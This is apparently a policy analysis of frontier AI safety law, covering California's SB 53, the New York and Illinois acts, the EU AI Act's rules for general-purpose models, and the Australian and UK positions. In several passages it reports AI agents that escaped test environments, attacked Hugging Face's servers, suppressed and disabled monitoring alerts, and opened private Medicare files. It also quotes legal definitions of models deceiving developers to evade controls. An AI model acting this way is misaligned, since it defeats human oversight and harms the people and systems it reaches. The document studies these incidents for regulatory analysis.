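A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

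Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also have a safety framework, include summaries of their risk assessments and the extent of any outside testing in the release report, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their models.

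Revenue is an odd way to identify the companies that can afford safety work. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could train a frontier model without having to produce a framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the act but cannot be fined under it.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes ordinary harms, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice.

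### The clause that makes a framework enforceable

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" make the framework binding, and the penalty clause imposes a fine on any large developer that fails to follow its own framework. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists fines for missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents, but omits this one.

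If a developer's framework promised two weeks of outside testing before each release and the developer skipped it, the best case against it before 2026 was probably that it had deceived its customers. Under SB 53, the attorney general needs to show only that the framework required the tests and the developer did not carry them out.

The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and what it does about models that might get around oversight inside the company. The attorney general could probably act against a framework that omitted any of the ten. But the act sets no minimum for them, so a company could comply by describing a weak approach to each. This is management-based regulation in which the company also decides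 how demanding its plan will be.

The company can also rewrite the plan, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, so a developer that expects its next model to fail a promised test can remove the test beforehand. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. SB 53 would not have prevented this even if the pledge had been part of the framework Anthropic keeps under the act.

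Rewriting a framework does not excuse an earlier breach, since the company had to comply with the version in force at the time. Cases are harder within the 30 days allowed for publishing a change. For example, a developer might drop outside tests from its framework on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. It could argue that it met the deadline. The attorney general could answer that a company must follow its published framework, so the old one still applied on 2 March. The attorney general's reading seems better, because otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by claiming afterwards that it had already changed its framework privately. Leaving the old version online while ignoring it might also count as a misleading statement. No court has decided this question.

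### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk under its framework. The framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, saying the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

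OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report it had released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for a long time.

If a company's own explanation settles what an unclear sentence in its framework means, vague drafting protects the company better than careful drafting does. A court need not accept that explanation, and SB 53 requires courts to interpret the act itself "liberally" to achieve its purposes. A judge might ask what an ordinary reader would have understood the framework to mean before the release. If that reader would have expected the safeguards in every high-risk case, OpenAI's clarification looks more like a material change, which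 belongs in a revised framework with a published justification.

In such a case, the act would excuse a false statement by OpenAI if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The act has no similar excuse for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI could therefore owe a penalty even if it honestly misread its own promise, although the attorney general would have some discretion over whether to seek one.

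The Midas Project couldn't take the dispute to court, because only the attorney general may sue for penalties under SB 53. He does not have to explain a decision not to sue. No public finding on the complaint had appeared by early December 2026, so OpenAI's reading had been neither confirmed nor rejected.

### What counts as an incident

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The deadlines are clear, but the list of incidents is short:

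- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

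Under this list, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. The July attack on Hugging Face shows the same gap. It is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage close to $1 billion. The only other item that might have applied is the one on deception, and OpenAI could have argued that its agents were targeting another company's servers, not OpenAI's own monitoring.

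A later episode fits the list better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. It is debatable whether that materially increased a catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report about it, because the act exempts incident reports from public records requests.

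In August 2026, OpenAI itself proposed broadening SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The requirement would cover attacks like the one in July. The proposal could still be sound even though it would also oblige OpenAI's competitors to pay for monitoring that OpenAI now has strong reasons to do anyway.

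### Who may enforce the act

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That is a small sum for any company large enough to face the penalty. The act doesn't define how to count violations. If a developer releases one model without a promised safeguard and millions of people use it, a court could in theory find one violation or many.

A frontier developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who reports a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. The employee is protected even if mistaken, provided they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

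A worker who suffers retaliation can sue, and a court can make the company pay her legal fees. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard probably makes the ban on retaliation the best enforced duty in the act, at least on paper. Its weakness is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happens to find a hidden test result has to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

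Whistleblowers matter more under SB 53 than they would under a law with inspectors. The act gives no official the right to enter a laboratory, run tests or demand the records behind a framework. The state mostly learns what developers choose to write down, what their employees report, and what otherwise becomes public.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after a subpoena and a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and has admitted losing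 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray it. Its spokesman said in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that the company has been open about its efforts to address it.

On the front of the complaint, Bonta cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both far older than frontier AI. The first big state case against a frontier developer therefore doesn't depend on SB 53, the first state law written for such developers, even though an accusation that a developer ignored its own policies sounds like a case under that law. The state could still make an argument based on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair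 and fraudulent ones, which allows the state to argue that a company broke another statute.

The attorney general has good practical reasons to use the older laws. SB 53 lets him seek a fine, while the older laws let him ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the practices he calls unsafe. He also doesn't have to fit the July attack into SB 53's short list of incidents. People who think existing law is enough can reasonably cite the suit as support, although it came four months after the attack and will probably take years to resolve.

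The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the attorney general could not get a full list of incidents from the company even during a formal investigation, and he had not received one through SB 53's confidential reports either.

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, 11 months after the act took effect. Developers may have complied, since much of what the act requires is publication, which the largest ones already did. They may equally have broken promises that outsiders could not check, or the attorney general may have preferred to use laws with stronger remedies. The lack of a penalty does not mean the act will go unenforced. Few new statutes produce a judgment in their first year, and Bonta's office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative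 Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly figures on the incidents it has reviewed. The figures will be anonymous, but a total of zero after the events of 2026 would suggest that the definition of an incident is too narrow.

### What New York and Illinois add

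New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden large developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as California's SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts. The amendment replaced the whole text with one modelled on SB 53 and dropped the ban, so neither New York nor California has such a ban, although both considered one within about a year.

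The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's thresholds, duty to comply with a published framework and 30-day rule on changes, but its deadline for reporting incidents is stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it can't delay the report by prolonging its internal review. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

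New York's main addition is a permanent office in the Department of Financial Services, whose cost large developers share. The office can make rules to carry out the act, and may consider requiring more reports if they would help safety and transparency. California's act gives its officials no such general power. New York developers also need the office's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months, whereas California developers can set another reasonable schedule themselves.

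From January, a large developer must file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement works more like a registration than a licence. Nothing in the act lets the office reject a statement because the company's model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final act also lacks the whistleblower protections and outside audits that were in earlier drafts.

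Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, follows the "same core regulatory template" as California's and New York's laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The act also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

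| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and attorney general |
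| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower provisions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from disclosure to verification. This improves on a system in which the state reads companies' own reports. An auditor at OpenAI in February could have checked whether the disputed safeguards existed, and would have had to decide whether the framework required them. But the audit covers only compliance, so a company could still pass if it dropped a difficult promise before breaking it.

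### California's rules for auditors

Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026, both regulating independent AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires developers to get an audit to do business, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

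Under AB 1405, anyone who sells audits of an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary, higher tier of "independent verification organisations" with state credentials. Developers have some reason to use auditors even when they have no duty to do so, because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm.

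That incentive also encourages a company to look for a lenient auditor. AB 1405 bars auditors with any financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. If officials decide that ordinary fees, even large ones, don't count as such an interest, California will keep the arrangement that corrupted the audits in Gujarat. The registration and record-keeping rules would at least make a dishonest auditor easier to find.

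Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year. In it, he also asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing AI safety laws and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. The order does not itself require OpenAI or Anthropic to let an auditor in, and California is building a register of auditors without such a requirement. Illinois has already passed the requirement but has no register.

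## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), can demand access to a model, order its developer to reduce a risk and impose a fine, whereas SB 53 gives California's officials no right to test a frontier model. The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later. Developers have until 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The extra year matters little for frontier models because developers replace them so often.

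### Documents for every model

The text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, gives every developer of a general-purpose model four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request
- tell companies that build the model into their own products what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
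- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training data, using an official template

Developers of free, open-source models are excused from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

These four rules are binding, and all except the copyright policy requirement are about disclosure. A developer could comply with all four even if its model gave users effective help with making nerve gas.

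### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The duties concerning catastrophes apply only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and there is no minimum revenue.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model meets the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as presenting a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. This power is a reasonable answer to Newsom's objection about small, specialised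 models. The Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes. Nothing in the article limits it to raising the number, whereas H.R. 9925 would limit the US Commerce Department in that way.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out what the developer of such a model must do. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which include attacking it in tests and documenting the results. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and it must protect the model and the hardware behind it with adequate cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks.

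Article 55 requires developers to "mitigate" risk, so they must reduce it as well as report it. In the EU, unlike in California, a developer that deletes a difficult test from its plan must still evaluate the model and reduce the risk, because the statute itself requires both.

Article 55 doesn't state how much risk is too much, and words like "adequate" can be read in many ways. The European Commission has published guidelines on the rules. Its *General FAQ* describes them as not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, so developers can't settle the meaning themselves.

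### How the Code of Practice works

Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to help developers comply with these general duties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The Transparency chapter, which includes a form to fill in, and the Copyright chapter are for every developer of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter is only for models with systemic risk and is much more demanding. A developer that signs it commits to the following.

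1. Write a safety framework that explains how it will find, measure and reduce systemic risks and how much risk it will accept, and give the framework to the AI Office.
2. Test each model for the main dangers, normally with the help of independent outside evaluators.
3. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable by its own criteria, and go ahead with the model only if it is.
4. Send the AI Office a report on the model, with the test results and the reasons for releasing it.
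5. Watch for problems after release and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Each developer chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, which is the usual weakness of letting companies write their own plans. But the AI Office sees those criteria and the reasoning behind each release, and can compare them across developers. The incident rule also covers thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, which SB 53 does not.

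Signing the Code is voluntary. The Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* points out, so the Commission can't fine a signatory just for breaking it. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself. But a signatory that ignored the Code would lose its main evidence of compliance and would still have every duty in Articles 53 and 55.

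A company that signs the Code can show compliance by following it, which the Commission says gives the company a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Signing does not give it immunity. Under both articles, only a formal European technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code fills in until such a standard exists.

A company that doesn't sign must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". It has to devise its own way to comply and persuade the Commission that it is good enough.

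| Developer | Chapters signed | What it must prove another way |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others | All three | Nothing, if it follows the Code |
| xAI | Safety and Security | Transparency and copyright |
| Meta | None | Everything |

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. Meta refused in 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and still had not signed by 30 July 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Its refusal suggests that the Code is voluntary in practice, because Meta lost the convenience of the Code but could stay in the European market. How much extra work a refusal creates will depend on what the Commission accepts as "adequate", and no public decision on Meta has tested that.

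### What the Commission has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, access models to evaluate them and require a developer to reduce a risk. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict a model's availability. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a large developer, that is far more than California's $1 million per violation.

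The Commission planned to use these powers gently at first. Its officials had been holding technical discussions with developers for a year, and it called such talks its "first tool of choice". On 31 July, two days before the powers took effect, officials said they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This approach has some merit, because a developer may explain a technical failure more freely in a meeting than in a legal reply, and officials who are still learning how frontier models work need those explanations.

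The first formal step came within weeks, when the AI Office sent out requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported two days later that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some requests concerned missing summaries of training data. The AI Office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55.

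Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether developers must answer. Under the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to models, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. For general-purpose models, Stan reports that refusing to answer can itself lead to a fine.

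OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the Office was asking advanced developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

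The Commission sent a second round of questions in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. The Commission received both companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

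On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not announced a formal proceeding, a finding of breach or a fine under the rules for general-purpose models.

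Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't enforce the Act. It got written answers about a frontier developer's internal failures within about three months of the first letters, while California was complaining in court that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas mostly with public material. It is not publicly known whether the Commission got fuller answers. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Commission's draft procedural rules would also give it five years to impose a fine, and that various investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

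People who want strict enforcement worry that the AI Office may lack the capacity and will to provide it. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The power to evaluate models is of little use without people who can do it, and the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for that purpose.

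The political risk comes from Washington. When the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine suggests that the Commission will sometimes act despite such threats. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that called for early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, which gives the Commission until about February 2027.

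### Whether the Act covers a laboratory test

If the Commission opens a case, the companies have a good legal argument. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Several lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to the hacks because they happened during tests.

A Commission official reads the exemption more narrowly, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. This reading makes practical sense because an agent that is attacking other people's servers is no longer just an experiment. But it is hard to find wording in the Act that ends the exemption when an agent escapes. Hardwareluxx's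 *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face.

Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. Bloomberg's sources mention a similar argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument should work well for a model already on the market when the developer tested it, but badly for one that the developer never released. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran only partly on an unreleased model, so OpenAI may not be able to rely on the exemption for all of them.

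The Court of Justice would probably have to settle the dispute, years after the tests in question.

### The Digital Omnibus

While the Commission prepared to enforce these rules, it asked legislators to postpone others. On 19 November 2025 it proposed amendments to the AI Act known as the Digital Omnibus. The final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems would have started to apply.

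High-risk systems are AI tools for sensitive tasks, such as choosing whom to hire, and AI components in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most are not frontier models. Their developers would have had to manage risks continuously, check training data and allow for human oversight. The new dates below come from Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

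| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

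The Commission argued that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems in applying the rules, which it had to fix for them to work. The most serious was that the technical standards for compliance were late. Without a standard, a company that has to meet a general duty may spend a lot of money on the wrong thing, or keep a useful product off the market because it can't tell whether the product is legal. Postponing a duty that companies don't yet know how to meet reduces protection less than it appears to, because many of them would have met it badly.

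Critics see the delay as deregulation. Before the proposal appeared, more than 100 civil society groups warned that the Commission's wider digital package, which included the Omnibus, would be a historic rollback of digital rights. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool in early 2027 loses the protection the Act would have given her, and she doesn't get it back when the duties start that December. The delay also rewards companies that didn't prepare and gives them a reason to expect another one.

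Some protection will still be missing after the delay ends. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in November 2027 and use it for years without it ever having to meet the new requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, because of possible overlaps with the EU's machinery law. Protection for people who work with AI-controlled machines will depend on what officials write into the machinery rules.

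The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* is correct that the regulation rolled back nothing already in force. But the high-risk duties were already law and were about to apply. Measured against enacted rules, postponing them was deregulation, even though late standards were a good reason to do it. The critics are right about this, as they were about Colorado.

Breaking the new bans can cost a company €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and victims can complain to regulators or go to court. The bans protect people from a serious harm that the original Act did not specifically prohibit, but they can't make up for the delay because they do nothing for job applicants.

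The EU postponed its rules for hiring tools but kept the duties for frontier models, which address catastrophic risk, on schedule. The Commission's text of Articles 51 and 53 marks passages amended by the Omnibus, and neither article has any. Article 55 had applied since August 2025, and the AI Office was asking developers about it within a month of the Omnibus taking effect.

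## How other governments have kept or dropped promises of mandatory safeguards

Australia and the United Kingdom both promised binding AI rules in 2024, but by early December 2026 neither had any in force for frontier developers, whereas the EU did. South Korea, Japan and China have laws or regulations written for AI, but of the three, only South Korea's imposes extra safety duties on the largest models.

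### Australia's ten guardrails

On 5 September 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, opened a consultation on the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), which proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in "high-risk" settings. Organisations that developed or used such systems would have to:

1. make someone accountable for compliance and publish how this works
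2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure their systems and manage the quality of their data
4. test models before release and monitor them afterwards
5. keep humans able to intervene
6. tell people when AI is making a decision about them, talking to them or generating what they see
7. let affected people challenge the result
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance
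10. carry out a conformity assessment to show that they had met the other nine

The paper also proposed applying the guardrails to general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. In its summary, the Australian Government justified new law on the grounds that its consultations had shown the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

On the same day, the government released a voluntary standard that also had ten guardrails, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia*. Conventus Law explains that companies were meant to use it to prepare for the mandatory guardrails. The first nine items on the two lists are essentially the same. The tenth mandatory guardrail would have made companies assess their own conformity to prove they had followed the other nine, while the voluntary standard asks them to consult the people their systems affect.

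The AIIA, a trade association for Australian technology companies, urged the government to adopt the mandatory guardrails before the next election (AIIA 2024). The government did not, and it won that election in May 2025. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails in an interim report. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the commission preferred existing technology-neutral laws because it feared that guardrails would discourage innovation.

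Australia's National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 set aside the mandatory guardrails. Established laws would "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks", as quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. These include privacy, consumer protection, copyright, workplace and online-safety law, according to MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and share information about risks. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported that the government had given business what it wanted. Legal and academic experts objected that existing law left gaps where automated systems make high-stakes decisions, while supporters praised the focus on innovation, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*.

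The government broke its promise of mandatory guardrails and kept only the voluntary version. This was not deregulation, since the mandatory guardrails had never been law.

### Mandatory standards again

The December policy lasted about seven months. On 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese declared an end to the case-by-case approach and promised to pass mandatory AI standards by early 2027, The New Daily (2026) reported. But much of what he wanted to mandate had little to do with dangerous models. In August, state leaders agreed to work on standards for data centres' use of energy, water and land, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet*. The July plan, set out in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, would also give artists control over whether companies train AI on their work. The ADM+S Centre, which studies automated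 decision-making, still described the policy as "softer standards" rather than hard regulation.

The Australian government began targeting frontier developers after an OpenAI agent got into government health data. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that in June, an agent collecting public health statistics opened private files containing general data from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI noticed in August and told the government in September through a public email inbox.

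On 10 November Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies, including a duty to report security breaches (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). A new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, and officials will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, which is sensible because a developer often knows about an escape long before anyone else.

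The November plan is still a promise, and it concentrates on frontier companies. The 2024 promise would have covered hiring software and medical tools as well as general-purpose models.

Head Topics also reports that the agent broke no current Australian law. If that is right, it is a strong argument against the December plan's reliance on existing law. But the evidence is thin. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no prosecutor or court has considered the question.

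### The United Kingdom's missing bill

Before the July 2024 election, the British Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans. The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

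In November 2025 a member of the House of Lords was still asking when ministers would publish a consultation on AI legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). When asked about a timetable in January 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions" (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). A month later he told Parliament that regulators should deal with the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use. That may well be right, but it does not explain why the government had not regulated the handful of developers that the manifesto had promised to regulate.

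Regulation at the point of use relies on existing regulators, such as those for data protection and product safety. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. None of them licenses or inspects frontier models.

After the summer's hacking incidents, *Artificial intelligence update* (7 September 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister, Narayan, warned of a possible "significant risk to public safety and national security" if AI advanced faster than the means of controlling it. He listed £115 million for two programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents with AI agents; official security advice; and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires critical services such as hospitals and power companies to manage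 cyber threats. The statement included no bill on frontier AI. Its measures would mainly protect the possible victims of an attack, whereas the 2024 promise was to bind the companies whose models might carry one out.

A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its inquiry had examined what regulation might be needed to protect human rights as people develop and use AI, according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The government became slightly more open to regulation. A spokesperson said in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient." On 23 September Narayan told the chair of the Commons business committee in a letter that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under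 consideration".

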